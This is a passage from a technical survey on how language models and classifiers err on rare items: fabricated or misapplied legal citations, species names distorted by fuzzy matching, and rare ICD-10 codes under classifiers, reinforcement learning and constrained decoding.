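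The citation's court, reporter, volume and year are consistent, since the *Federal Reporter* prints Second Circuit decisions and volume 995 dates from 1993. But page 348 of that volume falls in a different decision, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The error is detectable because a citation identifies its case both by name and by volume and page, and here the two disagree. A billing code on its own has no second identifier to check it against.

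### Famous and obscure cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) reported the first systematic test of how accurately language models answer questions about case law. They sampled 5,000 decisions from each of the three levels of US federal court (the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts). The sample was spread evenly over years and regions, so it contained many decisions that few people have read. They put more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. On questions with a checkable answer, the error rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

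Across all these questions, the models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. Some of that gap comes from the form of the citation rather than knowledge of the case. Each level of court has its own reporter, so "U.S." in a citation can only mean the Supreme Court, while a citation to the *Federal Reporter* could mean any of 13 appeals courts and one to the *Federal Supplement* any of 94 district courts. When asked which court had decided a case, GPT-4 made almost no errors on Supreme Court cases but was wrong on 49% of appeals cases and 83% of district cases.

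Asking for the citation itself is a better test of memory. These are the error rates when the prompt gave the name of the case and three worked examples:

| Model | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.9% | 46.8% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.1% | 92.0% | 94.2% |
| PaLM 2 | 83.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Llama 2 | 95.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-4 shows the reverse pattern, though it is unlikely to have learned more about obscure district court cases than about Supreme Court ones. Dahl and colleagues scored a refusal to answer as correct, so the reversal may mean that GPT-4 refused more often on obscure cases. They describe refusals as generally rare, but some of their other results are hard to explain without them. For example, when asked to quote a district court decision, GPT-3.5 had an error rate of 0% with a plain question and 100% with three examples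 in the prompt.

Comparing only Supreme Court decisions avoids the differences between reporters. Dahl and colleagues ranked these decisions by PageRank, a score that rises when many other decisions, especially much-cited ones, cite a case. Errors became less frequent as PageRank rose, and for every model except Llama 2 the error rate fell sharply from about the 90th percentile. GPT-4 similarly recalled mainly the HPO identifiers that appear most often in print. The models also did worst on the Court's oldest and newest decisions and best on those from 1953 to 1969.

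Asking a model whether a case exists was a poor check. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rarely said that a real case did not exist, but Dahl and colleagues attribute good scores on this question partly to a tendency to answer yes about any case. GPT-4 was wrong about nearly a fifth of the real Supreme Court cases, and Llama 2 was wrong about every real case when the prompt included examples.

### Free choice and forced recall

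Error rates in later studies vary widely depending on who chooses the case. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested 21 models on supplying or completing particular citations from US decisions without a database. All of them scored below 7 out of 100. On the tasks that relied most on recall, 20 of the 21 gave a specific but misleading answer more than 94% of the time.

Liu and colleagues had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents from 92 prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the cited volume and page. The share of false citations was about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

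A model drafting freely can choose to cite cases it knows well, whereas Chen's test specified the case. Coding is like Chen's test because the patient's fracture determines the code, so the model cannot substitute a more familiar one. Low error rates in drafted documents are therefore weak evidence that a model will handle rare entries correctly.

The drafting models did cite cases beyond the most famous ones. The median case in GPT-3.5's documents had more than 500 citations from other decisions, compared with only 105 for one GPT-4o model. The GPT-4o models drew on the widest range of cases but had the lowest share of false citations, so obscurity alone doesn't explain the error rates.

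Statutes give a clearer contrast between well-known and little-known law. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested three freely accessible models in Arabic and English on the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and its Saudi counterpart. In both languages, the models answered almost every GDPR citation question correctly, but most of their citations to the Saudi law were wrong. They gave 91% of the fabricated Saudi citations with high confidence. Since the language made little difference, the likely cause is that far more people have written about the GDPR.

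A wrong citation is more likely to match a real provision when the valid numbers are close together. The GDPR has articles numbered 1 to 99 with no gaps, so any wrong whole number in that range passes a check that the article exists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models produced 5,140 citations with a numeric identifier. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a provision that did not exist. A perfect check for existence would therefore have caught about one error in thirty. Accuracy ranged from 23.1% for the worst model to 90.3% for the best, GPT-5.4.

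*NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, found that models invented names of laws more often than article numbers. Working from memory, 33 models produced 19,815 nonexistent citations, 82% of which named a law that is not in the statute book. Most of these came from two small Nemotron models, while the 13 proprietary models invented almost none. The count covers only nonexistent citations, so a model with a count near zero may still have cited many real but irrelevant sections.

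### What a lookup catches

Court filings contain three different failures, and Liu and colleagues give real examples of each.

| Failure | Example | Does a lookup catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974) | Usually, but gaps in the database cause false alarms |
| The citation belongs to another case | *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.*, with a reference that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Only if someone compares the names |
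| The case exists but does not support the claim | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, on what a plaintiff must show about a defamatory statement; the decision does not address this | No |

Free Law Project, a US non-profit, runs a free lookup of more than 18 million citations on its site CourtListener. Its guide, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), warns that the lookup shows only whether a case exists, and that someone still has to read the case to see whether it supports the point. A later court may also have overturned the case. Checking this requires a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treated a case.

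Lookups are also less reliable for obscure cases, which are more likely to be missing from free databases. Liu and colleagues' test material included 132 correct citations that lookups in CourtListener did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as an agent with search tools, flagged 65.9% of them as false. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, because it more often looked for the case elsewhere. A failed lookup for a rare entry may therefore mean only that the list is incomplete. This problem does not arise with ICD-10-CM, whose official list is complete by definition.

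The same test measured how well agents find errors of all kinds. Liu and colleagues planted false citations, altered quotations, wrong page numbers and misstated holdings in excerpts from briefs, along with some misstatements that models had written. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, found fewer errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct. Half of the excerpts contained a planted error, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms in filings with fewer errors.

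### Research tools that retrieve sources

Tools that search a legal database before answering should mostly avoid invented cases, but they can still misread or misapply real ones. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 questions to three commercial products. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or wrongly said that a source supported a claim. Hallucination rates ranged from 17% to 33%. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%, while Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

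Retrieval alone is not enough to prevent errors. In preliminary tests by Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The case exists, the citation is right and the decision did set that standard, so a reader can find the error only by checking the case's later history. Magesh and colleagues point out that similar wording is a poor guide to which decision applies, because the answer also depends on the court and the date.

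Newer agents still leave out a lot. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models with web and case-law search on 413 questions written by practising lawyers. An answer passed only if it met every requirement and all its sources passed a check. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing on 42.9% of questions, compared with 8.7% without tools. Only 4.3% of all runs met every requirement but failed the source check. More often, answers left out a rule, authority or conclusion, which checking the cited sources would not reveal.

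### False citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

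The quarterly numbers for 2026 have fallen from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline to better models and tools. In June, Liu and colleagues had described the number of such filings as growing steadily.

Part of the decline may only reflect late reporting. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390. If they cover the whole database, 944 cases date from before 2026, which is 232 more than it contained in late December. Charlotin must have added those older cases since then, and may still add more from recent quarters. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database either, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations went unnoticed.

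The kind of error may also be changing. In February 2026, a US appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. If errors are moving from invented cases to misused real ones, lookups will catch fewer of them, and courts may notice fewer too.

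### Species names

The scientific name of the sanderling, a small pale wading bird, is *Calidris alba* (Pallas, 1764). *Calidris* is the genus, a group of related sandpipers. *Alba*, Latin for "white", is the epithet, which distinguishes the species within the genus. The authority, "Pallas, 1764", is the naturalist who first described the species and the year he did so, and the brackets mean he placed it in a different genus. In older books, the bird appears as *Crocethia alba*, now a synonym (a different name for the same species).

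Species epithets often describe an organism's appearance, behaviour or range, or honour a person, as Inoshita and Sugeno (2025) explain in *Evaluation of the Automated Labeling Method for Taxonomic Nomenclature*. A model that knows the genus can therefore guess an epithet from a description, and some of its guesses will be right. The numeric identifiers that databases assign to species contain no such clues. Models probably recall them as badly as they recall HPO identifiers, which are similar, but this is an inference from a different list.

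Models have more information about well-recorded groups. *Distilling Named Entity Recognition Models for Endangered Species from Large Language Models* (2024) queried GPT-4 about 607 species and allowed it to reply that it had no information. GPT-4 offered information on 97% of the birds, 71% of the fishes, 56% of the amphibians and 49% of the arthropods, which include insects and spiders. These figures don't measure whether the information was correct.

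Language models can be much better at classifying a species than at assigning its extinction-risk category. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) tested five models on species from the main international inventory of extinction risk. Their accuracy in taxonomic classification ranged only from 87.5% to 95.6% across groups of organisms. They gave the correct extinction-risk category for 50.8% of mammals but only 33.5% of amphibians. Classification is probably easier because all species in a genus belong to the same family, so the genus name reveals much of the answer, whereas models have to learn the risk category species by species.

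Common names can help a model when the scientific name is rare in its training data. *Prompting Scientific Names for Zero-Shot Species Recognition* (2023) looked for species names in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images used to train image models. Many scientific names never appeared, but almost every species appeared under either its scientific or its English common name. Image models generally recognised species best when prompted with the more frequent name.

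This approach fails for species that have no common name. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) ranks each species by the share of other species that have as many or fewer images in a large biological collection. It reports that some obscure invertebrates and newly described species have no English name in any of the authorities used. Even common species had faulty reference answers. For example, the source data labeled a Swedish or Danish name for the common juniper as English.

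The evidence on rare species names is thin. The studies compare broad groups such as birds and arthropods, or they test image models, so none of them shows how often a language model writes a nonexistent or wrong scientific name for a poorly recorded species. It is reasonable to expect such errors given the work on citations and identifiers, but how common they are is unknown.

### How name matching can hide an error

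Biologists usually check species names with a matching service, because requiring identical spelling would reject too many correct records. One such service is run by the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international database of species records. It splits a name into its parts and looks for an exact match in its backbone, a reference list that combines names from many sources. If there is none, it tries similar spellings. It reports a confidence score and whether the match is exact, fuzzy or only to a higher group such as the genus.

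Synonyms are the easiest case. For example, *Crocethia alba* leads to the accepted name *Calidris alba*. Homonyms, identical names for different organisms, need more information. *Oenanthe* is both a genus of birds, the wheatears, and a genus of plants, the water dropworts, because zoologists and botanists follow separate naming rules. The service can tell the two genera apart if the user also supplies the kingdom or family.

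Misspellings are riskier. Suppose a model reads a field note about a sanderling, remembers that the name has something to do with white, and writes "*Calidris albina*". No such species exists. A simple fuzzy matcher counts the single-letter changes needed to reach each real name:

- *Calidris alpina*, the dunlin: one change (b to p)
- *Calidris alba*, the sanderling: two changes (remove i and n)

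The matcher returns the dunlin, a real sandpiper that feeds on the same beaches. An exact lookup would have caught the invalid name, but the matcher has replaced it with a valid name for the wrong species.

Fuzzy matching works well for typing errors because the misspelling is usually close to the intended name. A model may instead invent a name based on the intended name's meaning, so the closest spelling can belong to another species. The risk of a wrong match is greatest in large genera, where many real names differ by only a letter or two, and when the correct species is missing from the reference list.

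The authority can reveal the error, much as a case name can reveal a wrong page number. If the model wrote "*Calidris albina* (Pallas, 1764)", the authority would fit the sanderling but not the dunlin, which Linnaeus described in 1758. But many records omit the authority, and a model can also make one up. It is safer to keep the original spelling and have a person review every fuzzy match on a model's output.

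Even an exact match shows only that the name exists. If the model had written *Calidris alpina* for the sanderling, the service would have accepted it without warning. A name can also become wrong when taxonomists split a species. Until the early 2000s, American ornithologists treated Wilson's snipe as part of *Gallinago gallinago*. Wilson's snipe is now *Gallinago delicata*, but the old name remains valid for the common snipe of Europe and Asia. An old American record therefore still matches exactly, and only the location of the sighting shows that the name is now wrong.

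## Trained classifiers and their pull toward common codes

A trained classifier chooses only among codes it has learned, so its errors are omissions or valid but wrong codes. Error rates are highest for rare codes because the classifier has seen few examples of how notes express them. The classifier also favors the more common code whenever the text is ambiguous, because that code is then usually more likely to be correct.

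### How PLM-ICD scores a note

*PLM-ICD* (Huang, Tsai and Chen, 2022) builds its classifier on RoBERTa-PM, a language model already trained on biomedical and clinical text. Such models usually read at most 512 tokens at a time, but the average discharge summary in MIMIC-III has about 2,000. The program therefore splits each summary into 128-token segments, runs each segment through the model and joins the results. This gives every token a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context.

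The next step is label-wise attention. Each code has its own learned weights, which determine how much each token counts. In a system trained on ICD-10-CM, the weights for S52.501A should be high on "distal radius fracture" and close to zero on the patient's diet. The program uses them to average the token vectors, so each code gets a different digest of the same note. It then computes a score:

score for code i = sigmoid(Lᵢ · Dᵢ)

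Here Dᵢ is the digest for code i, Lᵢ is a second set of learned weights for that code, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When Huang and colleagues gave all codes the same digest instead, micro F1 on the full MIMIC-III list fell from 59.8 to 48.0 and macro F1 from 10.4 to 4.6.

Every training summary is an example for every code, positive if coders assigned the code and negative if they did not. With 47,724 training summaries, a code with three positive examples has 47,721 negative ones. If the classifier learned only how frequent this code is, its best score for every summary would be 3 in 47,724, or about 0.006%. It has only the three positive summaries from which to learn which words should raise the score. If a doctor describes the condition in other words, the score may barely change.

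Edin, Junge and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*, retrained the leading classifiers under identical conditions. All of them performed poorly on rare codes, while note length had little effect. *Code Like Humans* (2025) reports that, in these results, a code's F1 rises with the logarithm of its frequency up to roughly 100 training examples and then levels off. Cheng and colleagues counted 100 or fewer training examples for 94% of the codes in MIMIC-IV.

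Researchers usually set one score threshold for all the codes on a list. For CoLa-ICD, Cheng and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.01 on a validation set and kept the one with the highest micro F1.

### Why the common code wins

Even a classifier with a perfect model of how notes express each code would often assign the common one. Suppose one code applies to 1 note in 100, a rare sibling applies to 1 in 10,000, and no note has both. These frequencies are the codes' prior probabilities, or priors. If a phrase appears in 40% of notes with the rare code and 2% of notes with the common code, it favours the rare code 20 to 1.

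| In one million notes | Common code | Rare code |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with the code | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share of these that contain the phrase | 2% | 40% |
| Notes with both the code and the phrase | 200 | 40 |
| Share of the 240 notes with the phrase | 83% | 17% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The priors favour the common code 100 to 1 and the text favours the rare one 20 to 1, so the odds are still 5 to 1 for the common code. The rare code becomes more likely only when the text favours it by more than 100 to 1.

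Assigning the common code to all 240 of these notes gets the most notes right, with 40 errors compared with 200 for the rare code. But if each code counts equally, the rare code is the better choice. Switching all 240 notes to it raises the rare code's recall from 0 to 40% and lowers the common code's recall only from 100% to 98%, so the average of the two rises from 50% to 69%. At odds of 5 to 1, the rare code is also the better choice if missing it does more than five times as much harm as assigning it wrongly, as it might with a disease that needs urgent treatment.

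PLM-ICD can return both sibling codes, but a threshold tuned to micro F1 still excludes the rare one. Returning one more code with probability p of being right adds 2p to the expected numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. At a micro F1 of 0.6, the best threshold is therefore about 0.3, provided that the scores are accurate probabilities. This threshold includes the common code, which has a probability of 83%, but not the rare one, at 17%.

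A lower threshold would improve the rare code's own F1. Returning the code on all 240 notes would raise it from 0 to 0.24. A separate threshold for each code could allow this, but tuning it requires validation notes with that code, and a code with three training examples may have none.

### Dividing by the prior

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, correct for frequency directly. They aim to minimise the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates for each class. The best answer is then the class under which the text is most probable, however rare that class is. Dividing each class's probability by its prior identifies that class. In the example, the common code gets 0.83 / 0.01 = 83 and the rare one 0.17 / 0.0001 = 1,700, which restores the ratio of about 20 to 1 in favour of the rare code.

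In practice, the correction works on logits, the raw scores that a network produces before converting them into probabilities:

adjusted logit = logit − τ × log(prior)

Setting τ to 1 amounts to dividing by the prior. Menon and colleagues make τ adjustable because a network's probabilities are often inaccurate, so a stronger or weaker correction may work better.

They tested the method on photographs. On iNaturalist, which contains species images, the correction lowered the balanced error from 38.7% to 34.0%, and building the correction into training lowered it to 33.6%. On a version of the ten-class CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, the error fell from 27.2% to 22.6% with τ at 1 and to 19.1% with the best τ.

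Balanced error leaves out most of the harm from false positives. In the coding example, the correction finds 40 rare items and creates 200 false positives, so five out of six notes under the rare code do not belong there. In the balanced error, those 200 notes count only as a two-point loss on the common code. For a hospital that bills for the rare code, or a registry that counts cases of a rare disease, the result would be much worse than the original omissions. False positives do less harm when a person chooses from a candidate list, and the same division can help build that list.

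The correction is also harder to apply to code lists than to photographs. Each photograph has one label, whereas a hospital stay usually has many codes. A prior based on one or two occurrences is a guess, and for a code that never occurred the formula divides by zero. Dividing by a small prior also magnifies errors in the scores. If the classifier gives an irrelevant rare code a score of 0.1% when 0.01% would be right, dividing by a prior of 1 in 10,000 yields 10, the same as for a common code with a score of 10% and a prior of 1 in 100. With thousands of rare codes on the list, some will have scores that are too high on almost any note.

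*Prior2Posterior* (2024) raises the related objection that dividing by class frequencies assumes the model has learned the probabilities accurately, which a model of limited capacity may not have done. The paper instead estimates the prior from the model's own predictions, so that the correction removes the model's actual bias.

Code frequencies also vary between workplaces, and a classifier learns those of its training hospital. Yuan and colleagues tested PLM-ICD, a system built for inpatient records, in an evaluation that included outpatient notes. Its performance dropped substantially, although many of its errors were structurally close to the correct codes. Different code frequencies may explain part of the drop, but outpatient notes are also shorter and more varied, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

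### Changing the training

An older remedy multiplies the training penalty for each example by the inverse of its class's frequency, so that errors on rare codes count for more. Menon and colleagues explain that this often achieves little because a large network can fit all its training examples, which reduces the penalty to zero whatever the weight. Their training method requires a wider score margin when the correct class is rare and the competing class is common than when the reverse is true.

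Another remedy rescales each class's final weights, on the assumption that common classes have larger ones. Menon and colleagues found that whether this holds depends on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the network during training. Weight size closely followed class frequency with one standard optimiser but not with another, Adam. PLM-ICD is trained with a variant of Adam, so rescaling may not help it.

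Unlike these methods, CoLa-ICD gives the classifier new information about how doctors describe a rare condition, taken from outside the hospital records. For each code, Cheng and colleagues collect the official description, along with synonyms from a large medical thesaurus. They also use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write abbreviations, common phrases and longer definitions. "History of tobacco use", for instance, may appear in a note as "former smoker" or "quit tobacco". Each term then serves as a separate query to find matching passages in the note.

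The classifier also uses a graph that links each code to the ten codes whose rate of appearing with it most exceeds the expected rate, so that information about those codes can help represent a rare one. Contrastive training moves the representation of a passage closer to that of the code it supports and further from those of 128 wrong codes. About 30% of these are the wrong codes most similar to the passage, which the classifier is most likely to confuse with the right one.

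The table shows micro F1 on MIMIC-IV by code frequency in the training data. PLM-CA is a classifier that uses no outside knowledge, and GKI-ICD is an earlier system that adds synonyms and information from the code hierarchy.

| Training occurrences | Codes | PLM-CA | GKI-ICD | CoLa-ICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19,532 | 0.023 | 0.127 | 0.204 |
| 11–50 | 3,906 | 0.153 | 0.303 | 0.359 |
| 51–100 | 960 | 0.273 | 0.398 | 0.426 |
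| 101–500 | 1,067 | 0.425 | 0.466 | 0.498 |
| Over 500 | 480 | 0.598 | 0.632 | 0.659 |

CoLa-ICD's score is nearly nine times PLM-CA's in the lowest band but only about 10% higher in the top one, as expected if outside knowledge substitutes for missing examples. CoLa-ICD scored 0.155 in the lowest band with only the official descriptions, so much of the improvement does not depend on generated text. Adding the thesaurus raised the score to 0.171, adding Gemini's terms instead raised it to 0.173, and adding both raised it to 0.204.

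CoLa-ICD also seems to use the right evidence. When Cheng and colleagues deleted the five tokens with the most attention for a rare code, the code's probability fell by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.037 when they deleted five tokens at random. In one MIMIC-III record, CoLa-ICD connected "actual drinking of bleach" with the code for caustic poisoning, which GKI-ICD missed.

An F1 of 0.204 is still far too low for use without human review. It may also vary with the choice of test notes, since many codes in this band occur only a few times. Cheng and colleagues averaged ten training runs with different random seeds, but this does not remove that variation. CoLa-ICD also keeps the single threshold tuned to micro F1, so the scores it assigns may contain more information about rare codes than the final list of codes it outputs.

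### Codes that benchmarks leave out

Published scores for the same classifier can differ several-fold because researchers prepare the data differently. Edin and colleagues found that earlier comparisons had used weak configurations and poorly sampled training and test sets, and had calculated macro F1 in a way that roughly halved it. Macro F1 can also change greatly depending on how researchers score codes that are missing from the test set. In Nguyen and colleagues' split of MIMIC-IV, about 65% of the codes are absent from the test summaries, so giving each of them an F1 of zero would limit even a perfect system to a macro F1 of about 35.

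Edin and colleagues built new splits that distribute codes evenly between training and test data, and removed every code with fewer than ten training occurrences. Wang, Li and colleagues retrained PLM-ICD on these splits in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*. The table compares their results with scores on the complete lists.

| PLM-ICD tested on | Source | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
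|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, all codes | Huang and colleagues | 59.8 | 10.4 |
| MIMIC-III, rarest codes removed | Wang and colleagues | 59.7 | 28.3 |
| MIMIC-IV, all codes | Cheng and colleagues | 56.7 | 4.9 |
| MIMIC-IV, rarest codes removed | Wang and colleagues | 59.6 | 23.7 |

Micro F1 hardly changes, but macro F1 nearly triples on MIMIC-III and is almost five times as high on MIMIC-IV. Removing the rarest codes is probably the main reason, although the new splits and the corrected calculation also contribute. On the complete list, PLM-ICD's macro F1 was less than half of CoLa-ICD's 10.8. A reader who saw only PLM-ICD's 23.7, measured after the rarest codes were removed, could easily conclude that it handles rare codes far better than CoLa-ICD.

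The filter is reasonable because a score based on one or two test notes is mostly noise. But it removes roughly three quarters of the codes in MIMIC-IV, by Cheng and colleagues' counts, so results on the filtered data provide no evidence about codes with only a handful of examples.

### Training a language model to write codes

Wang and colleagues used the filtered data to test whether further training can make a generative language model good at assigning codes. They compared four approaches on two small open Qwen models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. These included prompting the models without further training, sometimes with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, and supervised fine-tuning on discharge summaries paired with the reference codes.

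Reinforcement learning then started from the fine-tuned model. For each note, the model wrote eight lists of codes, and a program computed the F1 of each list against the reference codes. Training made the lists that scored above average more likely. The fourth approach added practice on missed codes. After each round, the researchers recorded which reference codes the model had missed on the training notes. In the next round, about half of the prompts named one to five of these codes and told the model that they applied. The selection favoured codes that were infrequent or often missed. At test time, the model received only the note.

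These are the results for the larger model on the full filtered lists, with the best of the prompting methods in the first row:

| Method | MIMIC-III micro F1 | MIMIC-III macro F1 | MIMIC-IV micro F1 | MIMIC-IV macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 5.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.8 | 17.4 | 52.0 | 20.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on F1 | 56.5 | 19.4 | 58.6 | 20.6 |
| Training on missed codes | 56.6 | 20.0 | 58.7 | 21.2 |
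| PLM-ICD | 59.7 | 28.3 | 59.6 | 23.7 |

Fine-tuning made the largest difference, partly because models that had not been fine-tuned often returned invalid codes or ignored the required format. The prompting scores are little guide to how larger models perform, since Claude Opus 4.6 without tools did far better in Yock and colleagues' tests.

Reinforcement learning raised micro F1 by 6.6 points on MIMIC-IV but macro F1 by only 0.6. With the smaller model, macro F1 on MIMIC-IV fell from 11.8 to 10.8, while micro F1 rose from 49.5 to 53.3. The reward explains this well, because a code that occurs in ten training notes can affect the score of only those ten notes, so the model gains more from improving its common codes. Practice on missed codes counteracts this, but it added only 0.6 points of macro F1 on each dataset.

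When Wang and colleagues restricted the task to the 50 most frequent codes, the generative model matched or beat PLM-ICD. After reinforcement learning, it scored a micro F1 of 73.6 on MIMIC-III, against 68.1 for PLM-ICD. On the full list, the generative model did worse than PLM-ICD because it left codes out. After training on missed codes, its micro precision on MIMIC-III was 62.9%, slightly above PLM-ICD's 61.0%, but its micro recall was 51.4%, against 58.4%.

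Generative coders have lower macro scores when researchers keep every code. *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) fine-tuned several models on two datasets with 8,929 and 16,155 codes. Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters reached a macro F1 of 9.8 on the first and 10.7 on the second. These scores rose to 11.7 and 12.0 when the model wrote semantic identifiers, which a program converted into ICD codes. Arbitrary code strings therefore account for some of the difficulty, but macro F1 stayed far below micro F1 (56.6 and 58.9).

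### Lowering the threshold

A classifier computes a score for a rare code even when it does not return the code. A hospital can therefore lower the threshold for the codes it most needs to catch, without retraining the model. PLM-ICD's scores contain useful information that is missing from the list of codes it returns. Its macro AUC on the full MIMIC-III list is 92.6%, which means that, averaged over codes, a note with a given code scores higher for that code than 92.6% of the notes without it.

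An average AUC of 92.6% is less helpful than it sounds. The MIMIC-III test set has 3,372 notes, so for a code that belongs to only one of them, an AUC at that level means about 250 other notes score higher than the right one. The average probably covers wide variation between codes, and a lower threshold would work well for some. For a code near the average, a threshold low enough to include the correct note would also produce hundreds of false positives.

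A generative coder has no comparable setting. It writes codes one at a time until ending the list is the most probable next step, and it gives no score for the codes it leaves out. In the example of the two siblings, a model that always picks the most probable continuation would write the common code on all 240 notes. If its probabilities were accurate and it sampled from them, the rare code would appear in about one run out of six. A developer could calculate the model's probability for every code on the list, but this would take thousands of calculations per note, and the results would depend on the codes already written.

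Wang and colleagues suggest rewards that give more weight to recall and rules that stop the model from ending its list too early. They also propose a hybrid in which a classifier supplies many candidate codes and a language model checks them against the note. A classifier with a low threshold could supply these candidates, and the language model would then have to reject most of them.

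## Retrieval, constrained output and agents that look codes up

A model that writes codes from memory can produce invalid ones, and a classifier cannot learn a code that has no training examples. Constrained decoding, retrieval and agents address these weaknesses by consulting the code list when assigning codes. All three nearly eliminate invalid codes, but they differ much more in how often they assign valid but wrong codes or miss rare items.

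### Blocking invalid codes as the model writes

Constrained decoding limits which tokens a model can produce at each step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the usual procedure. A parser reads the output so far and returns the tokens that could still lead to a permitted string. The program then masks all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which OpenAI's commercial service did not provide in 2023.

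Suppose a model has written "S52.501" for the broken wrist and gives the next token a probability of 0.5 for Z, 0.3 for A and 0.2 for D. Z is not a permitted ending. Masking it raises A to 0.6 and D to 0.4, so the correct code, S52.501A, becomes the most likely result.

Masking is less helpful when the model goes wrong earlier. At each step, the mask checks only whether some valid code begins with the text so far, not how much probability the model gives to the valid endings. Suppose the model opens with branch A with probability 0.6 and branch B with probability 0.4. Without the mask, only 1% of its continuations in branch A would be valid, compared with all of them in branch B. The table shows what happens in 1,000 outputs.

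| Method | Valid codes in A | Invalid codes in A | Valid codes in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 6 | 594 | 400 |
| Masking at each step | 600 | 0 | 400 |
| Conditioning on a valid result | 15 | 0 | 985 |

Both branches contain valid codes, so the mask allows both, and the model still picks A 60% of the time. It then has to finish with one of the few endings it considered very unlikely. Conditioning means keeping the model's own probabilities for complete valid codes and rescaling only those. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the formula for each step:

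corrected probability of a token = model's probability × (chance of a valid result after the token / chance of a valid result before it)

Before the first token, the chance of a valid result is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.406. Branch B therefore gets 0.4 × 1 / 0.406, or 98.5%, and branch A gets the other 1.5%.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a similar example with 17 permitted strings, all equally likely under the model. Only one of them, 00000, starts with a zero, and masking produces it half the time instead of once in 17. According to *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026), Park and colleagues described this distortion in 2024, and it also affects speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up generation.

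Exact conditioning requires computing the total probability of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical. A simple alternative for short strings such as codes is to have the model sample complete codes without a mask and discard the invalid ones. The remaining codes follow the conditioned distribution. In the example, this would take about two and a half attempts per code.

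However, conditioning could make rare codes harder to reach, because a model that has seldom seen the codes in a branch will usually give their valid endings little probability. If branch A is the right category for an unusual fracture and branch B is a familiar category, conditioning moves nearly all the output to B. Masking would keep 60% in A, although the ending would be little better than a guess.

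Both methods also remove a useful warning that a code is wrong. In the recall test by Soroush and colleagues, about 21 of every 100 ICD-10-CM codes from GPT-4 were invalid. A mask would have replaced all 21 with valid codes. Some of these might have been right, but a lookup could no longer catch the wrong ones.

Forcing a model to answer immediately can also make it less accurate. *Code Like Humans* tested a model choosing from a list of candidate codes. One version was restricted to those codes from the first token, while the other could reason freely before answering. Both were almost perfect when the list contained only correct codes, but the reasoning version's advantage grew as the researchers added similar wrong ones. The restriction itself may have done little harm, since the main difference was whether the model could compare the candidates before answering.

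### Searching the list, then choosing

A model that is given a list of real codes seldom produces an invalid one. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) gave 33 models search results from a classification for primary care. Invalid codes fell to almost zero for most models, and 28 of the 33 reached an F1 above 0.8. The remaining errors were mostly valid codes that did not fit the text, and the paper describes the models as overconfident.

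To build such a search, a program converts every description in the code list into a vector that represents its meaning. It converts the phrase from the note in the same way and returns the entries with the closest vectors. A language model then reranks these candidates or picks one. The system can fail at either stage:

share right = share of items whose code the search returns × share of those for which the model chooses it

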